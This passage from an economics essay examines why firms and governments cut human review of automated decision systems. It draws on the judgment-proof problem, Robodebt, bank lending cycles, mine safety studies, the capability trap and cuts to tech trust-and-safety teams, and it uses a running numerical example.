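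This design is closer to an experiment than Caskey and Ozel's, because a brokerage does not close because of conditions in its clients' factories. However, the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. A closure or merger would usually cost a company one analyst, yet the estimated effect is twice that of moving from the lower to the upper quartile of coverage. The estimates from the simpler comparison also vary by a factor of about four, depending on what the study controls for.

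The two findings are compatible, because being close to a target puts pressure on a company and being followed by more analysts brings it more scrutiny. When Bradley and colleagues included both factors in one analysis, injuries were still higher in companies that only just met their forecasts and lower in companies followed by more analysts.

A review team probably faces more pressure to help meet forecasts than scrutiny from analysts. Its salaries count against the forecast like any other expense, but analysts can't compare its catch rate with competitors' as they can with injury rates, because no comparable figure exists. Neither study observed rare, severe failures, so this is an inference from how the pressure and scrutiny work. If firms under pressure let injuries rise even though they must record them, some would probably also accept a risk that leaves no record.

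### When the loss is larger than the firm

So far the firm's owners would lose from the cut, because they would bear the whole $200 million. They would bear less if the firm could not pay it all. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses the incentives of someone who is "judgment proof", meaning unable to pay in full for the harm they might cause. A person with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm can lose only $30,000, and so has no more reason to prevent that accident than one that does $30,000 of harm. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

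Suppose the firm in the running example can lose at most $50 million. The review team lowers the yearly probability of a severe failure by one and a half percentage points, which is worth $0.75 million a year to the owners. The team costs $2 million a year, so the owners gain an expected $1.25 million a year by cutting it, while customers and other creditors lose an expected $2.25 million. If the firm had more than $133 million to lose, the owners would also be better off keeping the team.

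In Shavell's model, the firm chooses how much to spend on care. If it spends *x*, the probability of an accident is *p*(*x*), and an accident causes a total loss of *L*. Society does best when the firm minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *L*, but a risk-neutral firm that can lose at most *A* minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *A* instead. Suppose each million dollars spent on review halves the probability of a failure, so $2 million lowers it from 2% to 0.5%, as before.

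| Most that the firm can lose | Yearly spending that suits its owners | Yearly probability of a severe failure |
|---|---|---|
| $50m | none | 2% |
| $100m | $0.47m | 1.4% |
| $150m | $1.06m | 0.96% |
| $200m (the whole loss) | $1.47m | 0.72% |

On these assumptions, a firm with less than about $72 million to lose spends nothing on review. This matches Shavell's general result that a firm with few enough assets takes no care and that, above that level, care increases with assets. Better evidence about its reviewers would not change the decision of a firm on the first row, because the firm would cut even a team with a perfect catch rate if that team cost more than $1 million a year.

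The calculation above assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes proper care pays nothing, which gives it a stronger reason to take care. If keeping the review team counted as proper care, the firm would compare $2 million in salaries with a 2% chance of losing everything it has. It would keep the team if it had more than $100 million to lose, compared with $133 million under strict liability. Shavell concludes for this reason that the problem is less severe under negligence. A reply, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, argues that strict liability produces more care when care requires spending money rather than effort, so the general ranking of the two rules is open to dispute.

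A firm with little to lose has little reason to buy insurance, since most of the premium would cover losses it could otherwise leave to its victims.

If a firm collapses, its owners lose the future profits they expected as well as its current assets, so a young company with few assets and excellent prospects may be more careful than its balance sheet suggests. To limit its losses, a large company can place a risky activity in a subsidiary with few assets of its own. Size alone does not determine how careful a firm will be, because a larger company may also run systems that can do more harm.

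The manager who makes the decision is usually judgment proof too, meaning unable to pay the penalties for an accident. If only a $7 million penalty would outweigh the bonus, a fine cannot deter a manager with $1 million in savings. Pommey (2026) shows that when the people inside a firm are judgment proof, it matters which of them is penalised. A regulator then has to consider whether to penalise the person who took too little care or the employer who hired them. A standard result in economics holds that this choice otherwise makes no difference, because the people responsible can adjust their contracts with one another.

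### Robodebt

The Australian government can raise taxes to pay damages, so it is not judgment proof, and it has no shareholders or profit forecast. It still removed a human check from its automated recovery of welfare debts, known as Robodebt, to save money. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023.

In 2015 the Australian government expected Robodebt, its automated welfare debt scheme, to save more than A$1 billion over several years. Once staff stopped checking debts before raising them, welfare recipients had to prove the software wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. This shifted much of the checking, and the cost of errors, from the government to recipients.

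The Royal Commission into Robodebt found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income might not comply with the law, and that the proposal sent to cabinet left this out. The budget included the expected savings but not the possibility of having to repay the money. Robodebt therefore carried more than a small chance of failure, and, as with DuPont's pollution, the remaining uncertainty was whether anyone would make the decision-maker pay.

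Recipients, many of them on low incomes, paid first. The government refunded them and cancelled their debts only after legal challenges, and the class action settlement of 2020 added A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, after evidence from the Royal Commission had led the claimants to seek more. The two sums total A$587 million, on top of the refunds of money that the government should never have collected. This money comes from taxpayers and not from the ministers and officials who approved the scheme, although some of them suffered damage to their reputations.

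In the US state of Michigan, a system called MiDAS accused people of unemployment benefit fraud between 2013 and 2015, in many cases without any review by staff. When the state later checked about 22,000 of the automated findings, it reversed 93% of them. In 2022 it agreed to pay $20 million to settle with people it had wrongly accused, some of whom had waited years for their money.

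## Why safeguards weaken in good years

The pressure to cut a review team rises and falls with both the business cycle and the organisation's own cycle, which runs from one severe failure to the next. High demand makes every delay more expensive, and a long time since the last failure makes the risk seem smaller.

An organisation's own cycle may not coincide with the economic cycle. CrowdStrike introduced staged release for its pattern updates in response to its own failure in the outage of July 2024, not to a change in the economy. A competitor that had not caused an outage faced the same economy that month but was at a different point in its own cycle. In banking the cycles usually move together, because a recession produces bad loans at many banks at once. Researchers must therefore separate the two before they can say which one makes lenders less careful.

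### An expansion in numbers

Suppose the firm in the running example grows over five years until it makes four times as many decisions. Each reviewer can read only a limited number of decisions a day, so the team must also quadruple, which raises its yearly cost from $2 million to $8 million. A software fault now corrupts four times as many decisions before anyone stops it, so the loss from a severe failure rises from $200 million to $800 million. The team still lowers the yearly probability of that loss by 1.5 percentage points, which saves an expected $12 million a year. After salaries, the team's expected net benefit is $4 million a year, up from $1 million before the expansion.

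Review is worth more than before, but people see only a salary bill that has grown by about 32% a year. A manager can slow that growth without dismissing anyone by freezing hiring and asking the existing reviewers to read each decision in a quarter of the time.

| Choice after the expansion | Salaries per year | Expected loss per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the team grow with the volume | $8m | $4m | $12m |
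| Freeze hiring, so that the catch rate falls to 25% | $2m | $12m | $14m |
| Cut the team | none | $16m | $16m |

The freeze saves $6 million a year in salaries and adds $8 million to the expected loss. It also appears to improve efficiency, since the review cost per decision falls by three quarters. The firm then has a 93% chance of avoiding a severe failure over the next five years.

Growth could instead make failures more frequent, for instance because new customers bring unusual cases that the software handles badly. If the yearly probability of a $200 million failure without review rose from 2% to 8%, the expected yearly loss would again be $16 million. But a firm that had cut its review team would have a 34% chance of a severe failure within five years, instead of 10%, so it would be more likely to discover its mistake.

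Growth also reduces the share of reviewers who have dealt with a severe failure. Suppose the firm had one just before the expansion, and 15% of the reviewers who dealt with it leave each year. After five years, they would make up 44% of the team if its size had stayed constant, but only 11% if it had quadrupled.

Finally, delay becomes more expensive. Before the expansion, the good team just broke even if delay cost $1 million a year. With four times as many decisions, the same delay costs $4 million, and the team still just breaks even. But each decision may also be worth more in a boom, because prices are high and impatient customers can go elsewhere. If that raises the cost of delay by half, to $6 million, review costs $14 million in total and saves $12 million. The firm then has a sound reason to review less while the boom lasts, provided that it would bear the whole loss from a failure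 and that it restores the team afterwards. Uber made a similar trade-off when it removed the second person from its test cars.

### Banks that forget their bad loans

The most detailed evidence on how an organisation's safeguards change after its own losses comes from banks, where loan officers' judgement is a safeguard against bad loans. Berger and Udell (2003), in *The institutional memory hypothesis and the procyclicality of bank lending behaviour*, argue that this judgement deteriorates with time since a bank's last wave of losses. Officers who worked through the losses learned which borrowers, contracts and checks had failed. Some later leave or are promoted, and others forget. Meanwhile, the bank meets growing demand by hiring new officers who have never seen large numbers of loans go bad. They find it harder to tell weak borrowers from strong ones, so they approve some loans that the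 bank would once have refused.

To test this, Berger and Udell used 203,243 yearly records of American banks from 1980 to 2000. For each record, they searched the record's year and the ten before it for the year when the bank's allowance for loan losses was largest relative to its loans. They treated that peak year as the bank's last bust and counted the years since then, which ranged from 0 to 10 and averaged about five. They then checked whether banks lent more as this number rose, after allowing for each bank's financial health and size, local competition and the demand for loans.

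The test has two versions. The simpler one compares each bank with itself in other years, so it may also pick up effects of the business cycle that the other variables miss. The stricter one adds time effects, which remove whatever affected all banks in the same year, so a bank provides evidence only to the extent that its history differed from that of other banks.

| | Business loans | Commercial property loans |
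|---|---|---|
| Average growth per year | 6.5% | 11.0% |
| Extra growth for each year since the last bust, without time effects | 0.58 points | 0.24 points |
| The same with time effects | 0.53 points | 0.30 points |

On the stricter estimate, a bank's business lending grows about 2.7 percentage points faster five years after a bust than in the year of the bust. Controlling for time effects changes the results little, so the pattern comes mostly from the banks' own histories rather than the economy. It also appears in both decades and in banks of every size.

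However, lending may also grow faster because a bank that has recovered from its losses has more money for sound borrowers, and controls for financial health may not capture all of that effect. Berger and Udell did not measure the officers' skill or follow the extra loans to see how many failed. Their other tests gave mixed results. The smallest banks charged borrowers about 0.25 percentage points less five years after a bust, or about half that when the model included time effects, while large banks hardly changed their rates. In a survey of about 60 large banks, senior managers did not report easing their standards as the last bust receded. Berger and Udell suggest that these managers either did not notice the change or were trying to offset it. Standards at large banks may also have slipped very little.

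Their argument about loan review, a bank's internal check on its own officers, applies more directly to review teams. An auditor can verify a borrower's accounts and collateral, but a loan to a small business also depends on the officer's judgement of the owner's character, which is hard to verify from a file, so loan review relies heavily on how each officer's past loans turned out. Suppose that 10% of a careless officer's loans fail in a recession and 1% in an expansion, while a careful officer's rates are 4% and 0.5%. If each has made 100 loans, a recession will probably reveal the difference, but in an expansion both will probably have at most one failure.

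Managers who expect standards to slip have only crude remedies, such as charging whole classes of borrowers more or lowering the amount officers can approve. These measures drive away good customers and make the bank look less profitable than its competitors. Berger and Udell suggest that some banks may do better to tolerate weaker lending and find out in the next bust which officers were good. Managers can therefore choose to let a safeguard decline, even when the decline begins with forgetting. Outsiders are less able to object because they know less about the borrowers than managers do. Berger and Udell cite research which found that American bank supervisors rated banks more leniently during expansions.

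Fast growth can also make a bank's record look better than it is, because new loans take time to go bad. If 2% of loans fail two years after they are made, a bank with constant lending has yearly failures equal to 2% of that year's lending. If its lending grows by 30% a year, the figure is only 1.2%, because the failures come from the smaller number of loans it made two years earlier. Berger and Udell mention this effect, called loan seasoning, as one reason problems seem to arrive suddenly when an expansion ends. An automated system whose errors take months to come to light, such as one that miscalculates debts, would also look better than it is while its use was growing.

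### Treating a small risk as zero

Loan officers who forget their lessons become worse at spotting bad loans. Decision-makers may also come to believe that the danger has shrunk. In *Disaster Myopia in International Banking*, Guttentag and Herring (1986) define disaster myopia as a tendency to underestimate the probability of rare events that could ruin a bank, such as a run by its depositors or default by a whole group of borrowers.

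They trace it to two mental shortcuts. People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can recall an example, so their estimate falls as the last disaster recedes into the past. (Someone who reasons correctly from a clean record would also lower the estimate, as in Benoît and Dubra's model.) Once the estimate is low enough, people stop thinking about the risk and treat it as zero.

This second shortcut could explain why an organisation abolishes a safeguard instead of shrinking it. Suppose a manager ignores any yearly risk below 1%. Spending on review falls gradually as the manager's estimate declines from 2% to 1.1%, then drops to nothing at 0.9%. The rule also leaves out the size of the loss. After the expansion in the running example, a 0.9% chance of losing $800 million is an expected loss of $7.2 million a year, well above the $4 million that justified the team when the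 firm was small.

Experience may take a long time to correct the belief that a rare risk can be ignored. A bank that ignores such a risk may survive for decades, and in the meantime it can take business from a careful bank that charges enough to build up a reserve. Conditions also change between disasters. Guttentag and Herring contrast the economy with a plain that floods every 25 years on average, where several centuries of records can give a good estimate of the chance of a flood as long as the climate and terrain stay the same. Banking and software seldom stay the same for that long.

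Guttentag and Herring's evidence includes American banks' lending to other countries, which grew quickly in the 1970s. After a debt crisis began in 1982, eight of the ten largest American banks disclosed that they had lent more than their equity to five countries in difficulty. Three had lent more than twice their equity. These figures show that the banks took a large risk, but not that they misjudged it. Guttentag and Herring concede that when the probability of a disaster is unknown, nobody can prove that a bank took too much risk, even after the disaster happens. They also point out that bankers who knew the odds could have made the same loans because they expected government rescues and were paid for short-term results.

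Forecasts are better evidence of what bankers believe. *Imperfect Expectations in Loan Loss Forecasts* (Bhojraj, Kleymenova and colleagues, 2025) used confidential data from American bank supervisors and found that banks' loan loss forecasts overreact to current conditions. A bank that makes this mistake will forecast too few losses in good years. Because the finding concerns loan losses in general, it is stronger evidence that people extrapolate from the present than that they round small risks down to zero.

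### Drift without a decision

A safeguard can also weaken without anybody choosing to weaken it or changing their view of the risk. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, described an organisation as working within three limits, beyond which it fails financially, overloads its staff or has accidents. Managers avoid financial failure by demanding efficiency, and staff avoid overload by finding easier ways to do their jobs. Both habits move the organisation towards the accident limit. People soon notice when money is short or there is too much work, but they may not find out where the accident limit is until they have crossed it.

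In the running example, the firm might reduce the time that reviewers have for each decision by a tenth every year. Nobody ever proposes a large cut, but after eight years the reviewers have 43% of their original time. If their catch rate falls in proportion, from 75% to 32%, the yearly probability of a severe failure rises from 0.5% to about 1.4%. The firm still has a 92% chance of getting through all eight years without one. An expansion speeds up this drift, because a growing workload gives reviewers more reason to take shortcuts and managers more reason to approve of them.

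Rasmussen's model is a diagram and an argument, not a measurement. The diagram's caption, reproduced in the blog post *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021), predicts that under strong pressure behaviour "will very likely migrate" towards the limit, but it doesn't give a speed. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* turns the idea into a computer simulation, which reproduces the drift in a variety of scenarios. This shows that the drift follows from the model's assumptions, but not that real organisations behave this way. The model is also hard to refute, because if an organisation has had no accident, one can always say that it has not drifted far enough yet.

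### Metal prices and injuries in mines

Even if everyone knew the risk exactly, an expansion could still weaken safeguards, because time spent on safety means giving up more revenue when output sells for more. But an expansion also gives firms more money to spend on safety. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025) examined which effect is stronger in American metal mines.

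They begin with a model of a mine that chooses how much to produce and how much safety equipment to use. In simplified notation, the effect of a higher metal price on accidents is

d*A*/d*p* = *a* × d*q*/d*p* − *b* × d*E*/d*p*.

Here *A* is the number of accidents, *p* is the price, *q* is output and *E* is the amount of safety equipment. The factor *a* is the number of extra accidents that come with another unit of output, partly because the mine spends less time on training, and *b* is the number of accidents that another unit of equipment prevents. A higher price leads the mine to produce more, which adds accidents, but it also makes safety equipment easier to finance, which reduces them. Theory alone does not determine which effect is larger.

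Metal prices help answer this question because world markets set them. When Russia sold large quantities of aluminium after the Soviet Union dissolved, for instance, the price fell for reasons unrelated to safety in American mines. Charles and colleagues combined the prices of 16 metal commodities with quarterly records of injuries and government inspections from 1983 to 2015.

| | Estimated effect of a 1% rise in the metal's price |
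|---|---|
| Hours worked | +0.33% |
| Injuries and illnesses per full-time worker | +0.15% |
| Safety violations found in routine inspections | +0.13% |
| Violations that inspectors attributed to high negligence | +0.05% |

These numbers are small, but metal prices can change a lot. If the relationship holds for large changes, doubling the price would raise the injury rate by about 11%. Charles and colleagues also checked whether future prices predicted current injuries, which would have suggested that something else explained the result, and found no such link.

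To isolate the effect of money, they used mines whose parent company also owned mines producing a different metal. Suppose a company owns a gold mine and a silver mine. When the price of silver rises, the company has more cash to spend on the gold mine, but gold sells for no more than before. An hour of training at the gold mine therefore costs the same in lost output. In the formula, d*q*/d*p* is zero here, so only the safety equipment matters and accidents should fall.

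The data fit that prediction. A 1% rise in the prices of the metals produced by a mine's sister mines lowered the mine's injury rate by 0.021%, while a 1% rise in the price of its own metal still raised injuries by about 0.12%. A company would be less likely to move workers between counties, but the fall was about the same when Charles and colleagues counted only sister mines in other counties. The effect disappeared when they instead used the price of a randomly chosen metal that the company did not produce.

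A mine probably receives only part of what its sister mines earn, so this comparison does not show that lost output matters six times as much as money. But the opposite signs show that the two effects are distinct. A shortage of money makes mines more dangerous, which matters most in a downturn. In a boom, the greater value of lost output more than cancels the safety benefit of extra money.

### New workers, longer hours and unreported injuries

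Mines hire when prices rise, and new workers have more accidents. For each 1% rise in price, injuries rose by about 0.14% among miners with less than three years in the industry and by 0.06% among those with more. Charles and colleagues conclude that inexperience explains only part of the increase. Even that part can reflect weaker safety practices, since an expanding firm may hire people faster than it can train them.

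Longer hours are harder to rule out as a cause. Tired miners have more accidents, and anyone who works longer has more time to have one. Injuries from falls and contact with machinery increased as well as injuries from over-exertion, so fatigue is probably not the only cause. Charles and colleagues estimate that total injuries rose by 0.14% and hours by 0.33%, which on a simple comparison would mean fewer injuries per hour, yet they also find that the injury rate rose. The discrepancy may come from quarters in which a mine had no injuries, because the study adds a small number to each figure before taking logarithms. The size of the effect on the injury rate is therefore less certain than it appears in the table.

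A third possibility is that workers only reported more injuries, and the actual number did not increase. Boone, van Ours and two co-authors made this argument in 2011, according to Charles and colleagues. A worker who fears dismissal may hide an injury in a recession, when losing a job is more likely, and report the same injury in a boom. Accident statistics would then make recessions look safer than they are.

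Charles and colleagues tested this by looking at injuries that are hard to hide, such as traumatic injuries from a single event, and at injuries that caused death, permanent disability or days away from work. Both groups increased when prices rose. The test is not perfect, because a frightened worker might still come to work injured rather than take a day off. The inspection results are a separate check, because inspectors do not rely on workers to report violations, though a busier mine may also give an inspector more to find.

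Fewer incident reports in a busy year may mean that an automated system has improved, or that staff have no time to fill in the form. Automatic logs depend less on anyone's willingness to report, but somebody still has to read them, and at Knight Capital 97 automated emails went unread.

### From loans and mines to automated systems

None of this evidence comes from automated decision systems, and some of it applies to them better than the rest. The effect of lost output probably applies well, because many software safeguards take time. Human review, a second technician's check and staged release all delay the product, much as training interrupts work in a mine. Monitoring software and automatic limits mainly cost money. A firm in a boom might therefore rush its reviews while buying better monitoring, and its total spending on safety could rise even as its reviewers caught fewer faults.

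The size of the effect is much harder to apply to automated decision systems. Managers in the study let injuries rise even though they could see the consequences, since their mines averaged nearly two injuries a quarter. A firm that faces only a small chance of a severe failure gets no such warning, so it could cut safeguards more sharply in a boom. On the other hand, extra output may be more dangerous in a mine than in a software company. Miners who want more ore may have to dig into less stable ground, whereas software can often process another thousand ordinary payments at no greater risk per payment. That risk rises when an expansion brings unfamiliar cases or leaves reviewers short of time.

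Banks also deal with failures more often than most operators of automated systems do. Bad loans are frequent enough for Berger and Udell to find a worst year within each eleven-year period, and loan officers relearn their job by dealing with them. With a good review team, the firm in the running example has a severe failure once every 200 years on average. Its reviewers may therefore keep forgetting how to do their job, unless near misses or other firms' failures remind them.

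After a failure, programmers can write an automatic test that checks for the same fault before every release. Unlike a loan officer's memory, the test remains when staff leave. But it protects the firm only while people keep it and understand what it is for. When demand is high and a release is late, programmers are easily tempted to delete a failing test whose purpose nobody remembers.

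## Cuts in downturns and tightening after failures

In a recession, a firm has fewer customers waiting, so delays do less harm, which should take some pressure off human review. But the firm is also short of cash, and reviewers are easy to cut because losing them doesn't reduce revenue.

Suppose the firm in the running example has finished its expansion when demand weakens. Its review team costs $8 million a year and saves an expected $12 million. If the firm can borrow at 10%, keeping the team costs it $8.8 million by the end of the year, so it should borrow to keep the team. Cutting the team is rational only if the firm values a dollar today more than $1.50 of later loss avoided ($12 million divided by $8 million).

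Cash can be worth that much to a firm that cannot borrow. Suppose the firm is worth $1 billion if it survives the year, and an extra $8 million in the bank raises its chance of surviving by one percentage point. The $8 million is then worth $18 million to the owners, because the better chance of survival adds $10 million. The threshold is also easier to reach if the firm would pay for a failure only after years of litigation. With a five-year wait, an interest rate of 8.4% is enough.

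Even a desperate firm should first ask whether it can find $8 million elsewhere. Part of the cut may be justified anyway, since a firm that handles a fifth fewer decisions needs a fifth fewer reviewers. But other cuts do harm sooner. A salesperson who costs $100,000 and brings in $150,000 is as valuable, on average, as $100,000 spent on this review team. Dismissing the salesperson leaves the firm $50,000 worse off within the year, while cutting $100,000 from the review team leaves it $100,000 better off in 98 years out of 100.

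### Debt, cash and injuries

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, tested whether a shortage of money makes workplaces less safe by matching American injury records from 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of 2,251 companies. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation (about 22% of its assets), injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the following year, and injuries that kept someone off work were 6.5% higher. They note that earlier studies found smaller effects from safety inspections that ended in a penalty.

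Badly run companies might both borrow heavily and injure more people, so Cohn and Wardlaw also studied three events that changed some companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. For each event, they compared the affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones.

| Event | Companies affected | Change in injuries per standard deviation of cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday on foreign profits, 2004 | Those with foreign profits gained cash | 8.7% fewer |
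| Credit crisis, 2007–2008 | Those with large debts falling due lost cash | 11.9% more |
| Oil price swings, 2002–2009 | Oil producers gained cash when prices rose (the study counts only their non-oil workplaces) | 8.4% fewer |

A one-standard-deviation change in cash flow is large, equal to 14.6% of a company's assets. The tax holiday gave the affected companies roughly 28% of that amount, so it would have reduced their injuries by about 2.4%.

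The credit crisis is the closest of the three events to an ordinary downturn, but it is the weakest test. The companies with large debts falling due differed from the others in several ways, and their injury rates had been following a different trend before the crisis. Cohn and Wardlaw tried to correct for these differences one at a time, and the estimate kept the same sign. The oil test is limited by its sample of only 19 oil companies. The evidence is stronger because all three tests found effects in the same direction, and because Charles and colleagues found fewer injuries in metal mines when only the parent company's cash increased.

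However, Cohn and Wardlaw cite an earlier study by Filer and Golbe that found fewer safety violations at firms with more debt. They reply that its sample was small and that a firm can cut safety spending in ways that injure people without breaking a rule.

Lenders can add to the pressure. The Safety Mag quotes Wardlaw as saying that companies with cash-flow trouble often end up "servicing the debt at the expense of softer claims". If a company breaks the terms of a loan, its lenders gain more say over its spending. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that their demands for lower costs make the company's workplaces less safe.

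These savings also cost the owners money. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each additional injury lowers a company's value by about $99,000, though they advise caution with the figure. A company with plenty of cash would therefore often lose money by cutting safety, and a company short of cash may cut it even if it knows this. Such cuts sometimes lead to severe failures. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people, and investigators partly blamed a decision not to replace a worn valve, which was made under pressure to cut costs.

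### The capability trap

A firm that cuts prevention to get through a bad year may intend to restore it afterwards, but this is often difficult. When staff spend less time on prevention, faults build up and repairs take more of their time, which leaves even less for prevention. Repenning and Sterman call this loop the capability trap.

Cutting maintenance looks like a success at first, because equipment and software do not deteriorate immediately and staff can spend the saved hours on output. Repenning and Sterman call the delay before reliability falls a "grace period".

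For example, suppose a software team has 1,000 hours a month and spends 200 on prevention, 300 on repairs and 500 on new work. Its manager stops all prevention, and repairs then grow by 10% a month. (These figures are invented.)

| | Prevention | Repairs | New work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 200 hours | 300 hours | 500 hours |
| Month 1 | none | 300 hours | 700 hours |
| Month 4 | none | 399 hours | 601 hours |
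| Month 7 | none | 531 hours | 469 hours |
| Month 12 | none | 856 hours | 144 hours |

The team does more new work than before for six months, but by the eleventh month it has lost all of that gain. Restoring prevention in month 7 would reduce new work further, from 469 hours to 269, before it brought any benefit. In month 12 the team could not restore prevention without overtime or more staff, because repairs and prevention together would take 1,056 hours.

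Managers may also draw the wrong lesson from the grace period. In one of Repenning and Sterman's examples, a manager demands more output and gets the equivalent of six extra hours of work per person each week. Two come from shorter breaks and four from skipped training and improvement work. The manager sees only the total and concludes that the staff had been slacking and that pressure works.

Repenning and Sterman trace this pattern in chemical plants back to cost cuts after the 1973 oil crisis and the recession that followed. By 1991 DuPont was spending 10% to 30% more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, relative to the value of its plants, and its equipment ran 10% to 15% less of the time. Some of its plants then adopted a programme that used a simulation game to teach staff about the loop and had them work on removing the causes of breakdowns. Maintenance costs fell by an average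 of 20% at those plants and rose by 7% at 23 comparable ones. At a BP refinery in Ohio that used the same game, maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but the average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58.

This evidence is promising, but neither company assigned the programme to plants at random, and plants with keener managers may have tried it first. Such gains are also fragile. At DuPont, company-wide job cuts later took staff away from the programme and limited its spread.

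Many organisations cut prevention and come to no obvious harm. Repenning and Henderson (2010), in *Making the Numbers?*, suggest that a threshold explains this. A firm with capability to spare can cut corners to meet a profit target and recover afterwards, but the same cut can send a weaker firm into accelerating decline. Lyneis and Sterman (2016), in *How to Save a Leaky Ship*, studied a large research university that had fallen into this trap with its buildings and energy use, despite a big endowment and a long time horizon. They conclude that escape takes investment large and sustained enough to reverse the decline. Because of the threshold, a small increase in the maintenance budget may achieve nothing lasting.

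Venture in Security's *Nobody ever gets credit for fixing security problems that never happened* applies the idea to computer security teams, which can spend so much time on alerts and incidents that they never fix the underlying weaknesses. This practitioner's essay presents no data, but security work has all the parts of the loop.

The loop depends on ordinary faults, which are frequent enough to take up people's time. A severe failure that happens once in 50 years creates no extra repairs in the meantime, so its grace period could last for decades. Ordinary faults can still contribute to severe failures by taking up the time of people who would otherwise be preventing them. *The Capability Trap*, a conference abstract, suggests that the fatal collapse of the I-35 bridge in Minneapolis began this way.

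### Trust-and-safety and AI ethics teams, 2022 to 2023

Technology companies cut many teams of this kind in 2022 and 2023, after online advertising weakened and interest rates rose. Twitter, now called X, fits the evidence on debt best. Elon Musk bought it in October 2022, partly with about $13 billion in loans that the company itself had to service. A week later he dismissed about half of its staff, saying that it was losing more than $4 million a day. He cut nearly all of the team that studied harm caused by Twitter's algorithms, as well as some of the trust-and-safety staff, who enforce a platform's rules on harmful content. In January 2024 Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, published figures from the company showing that it had cut trust-and-safety staff by 30% worldwide and engineers working on trust and safety by 80%.

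A shortage of cash explains much less at Meta and Microsoft. In September 2022 Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, which looked for possible harms in new products, and over the following months it announced 21,000 job cuts across the company. It blamed weaker revenue and its own over-hiring. Yet Meta made a profit of $23 billion in 2022 and spent about $28 billion buying back its own shares. Microsoft, which was even more profitable, dismissed the last members of its ethics and society team in early 2023 as part of 10,000 job cuts. The newsletter Platformer reported that an executive had earlier told the team about intense pressure to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Pressure to avoid delays usually threatens safeguards in a boom, and AI was already booming while the rest of the industry cut back.

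The known consequences are mostly frequent harms, and they do not show whether a rare, severe failure became more likely. According to the eSafety Commissioner, Twitter became 20% slower to respond to reports of hateful posts and 75% slower to respond to reports of hateful direct messages. Musk also changed the rules and restored banned accounts, so staff cuts cannot explain every change in what users saw. In July 2023 he said advertising revenue had fallen by about half, which left the company even shorter of cash. Advertisers had several reasons to leave, but if weaker moderation was one of them, the cuts lost the company some of the money they saved.

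Some of the work has returned or survived elsewhere. X announced plans in January 2024 to hire 100 moderators in Texas, shortly before its chief executive testified to the US Senate about child safety. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI and reported in 2024 that more than 400 people worked on responsible AI. Meta continued to make cuts even when its profits rose. It split up its Responsible AI team in late 2023, and in January 2025 it ended independent fact-checking in the United States and limited most automatic detection to serious violations. Meta argued that its systems had been making too many mistakes, perhaps one or two in every ten removals. Concentrating on the worst cases could be a sensible use of reviewers, but to judge whether it is, outsiders would need to know what share of those cases Meta catches.

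### Coal mines after a disaster

Organisations can also spend too much on safeguards, especially after a failure. In *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues (2015) studied American coal mines from 2000 to 2014. Five mines had disasters, defined as accidents that killed at least five people, in that period. The study excludes those five and follows other underground mines in the same state, which were undamaged but whose operators had seen what could happen.

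In the second year after a disaster, these mines produced 11% less coal per hour worked. Their rate of less severe accidents fell by 18% and their rate of deaths by 80%. Government inspectors did not visit them more often, so their operators seem to have changed their behaviour because they feared blame or now saw the danger as greater. The number of managers in the state's coal industry rose by more than 40%, which suggests closer supervision.

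To compare the costs with the benefits, Gowrisankaran and colleagues valued each death avoided at $6.5 million, based on the extra pay workers require to accept dangerous jobs.

| | Value per hour worked |
|---|---|
| 0.26 fewer deaths per million hours, at $6.5 million each | $1.69 |
| 7.93 fewer less severe accidents per million hours, at $30,000 each | $0.24 |
| Total value of the added safety | $1.93 |
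| Cost of the 12.1% more working hours needed to keep output constant, at $40 an hour | $4.84 |

The lost output was therefore worth 2.51 times as much as the added safety. The true ratio may be higher, because the disaster probably did not cause the whole 80% fall. Deaths in these mines were already unusually low in parts of the two years before a disaster. Placing a higher value on a life would reduce the ratio, but the added safety would be worth as much as the lost output only at about $17.7 million per death avoided.

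The calculation also leaves out any benefit from preventing disasters. The study excludes the five mines that had disasters, so its accident rates cannot show whether extra care prevents them. Those five accidents killed 68 people, 23% of all deaths in underground coal mines during the period. If extra care also reduced disaster deaths by 80%, it would be worth roughly another $0.47 an hour, and the ratio would fall to about 2. The mines would still have overspent, though this rough estimate ignores the cost of a wrecked mine.

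The mine owners spent more on safety than was worthwhile for society, but the spending may still have been in their own interest. An owner who expected the next accident to bring prosecution or public anger had good reason to spend more than the injuries alone would justify. After the Upper Big Branch explosion of 2010, which killed 29 miners, prosecutors indicted the chief executive of the company that owned the mine.

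Accidents that killed a single miner had less effect. Inspections at the mine rose by 31% over the next year and less severe accidents later fell by 14%, but Gowrisankaran and colleagues found no clear change in productivity or in severe accidents.

### How long the tightening lasts

Some tightening after a failure is reasonable, because a failure is strong evidence about the risk. But someone whose estimate rests on little evidence will overreact to a failure, just as they relax too quickly without one. In the earlier comparison, after ten years without a serious fault, the expert put the yearly chance of one at 1.8% and the manager put it at 1.0%. If a serious fault arises in the eleventh year, the expert's estimate rises to 2.7% and the manager's to 5.7%. For the firm at its original size, the manager would now pay up to $8.6 million a year for a review team that the expert values at about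 $4 million.

If the manager kept learning only from the record, another 69 years would have to pass without a serious fault before the manager again thought the team was not worth $2 million a year.

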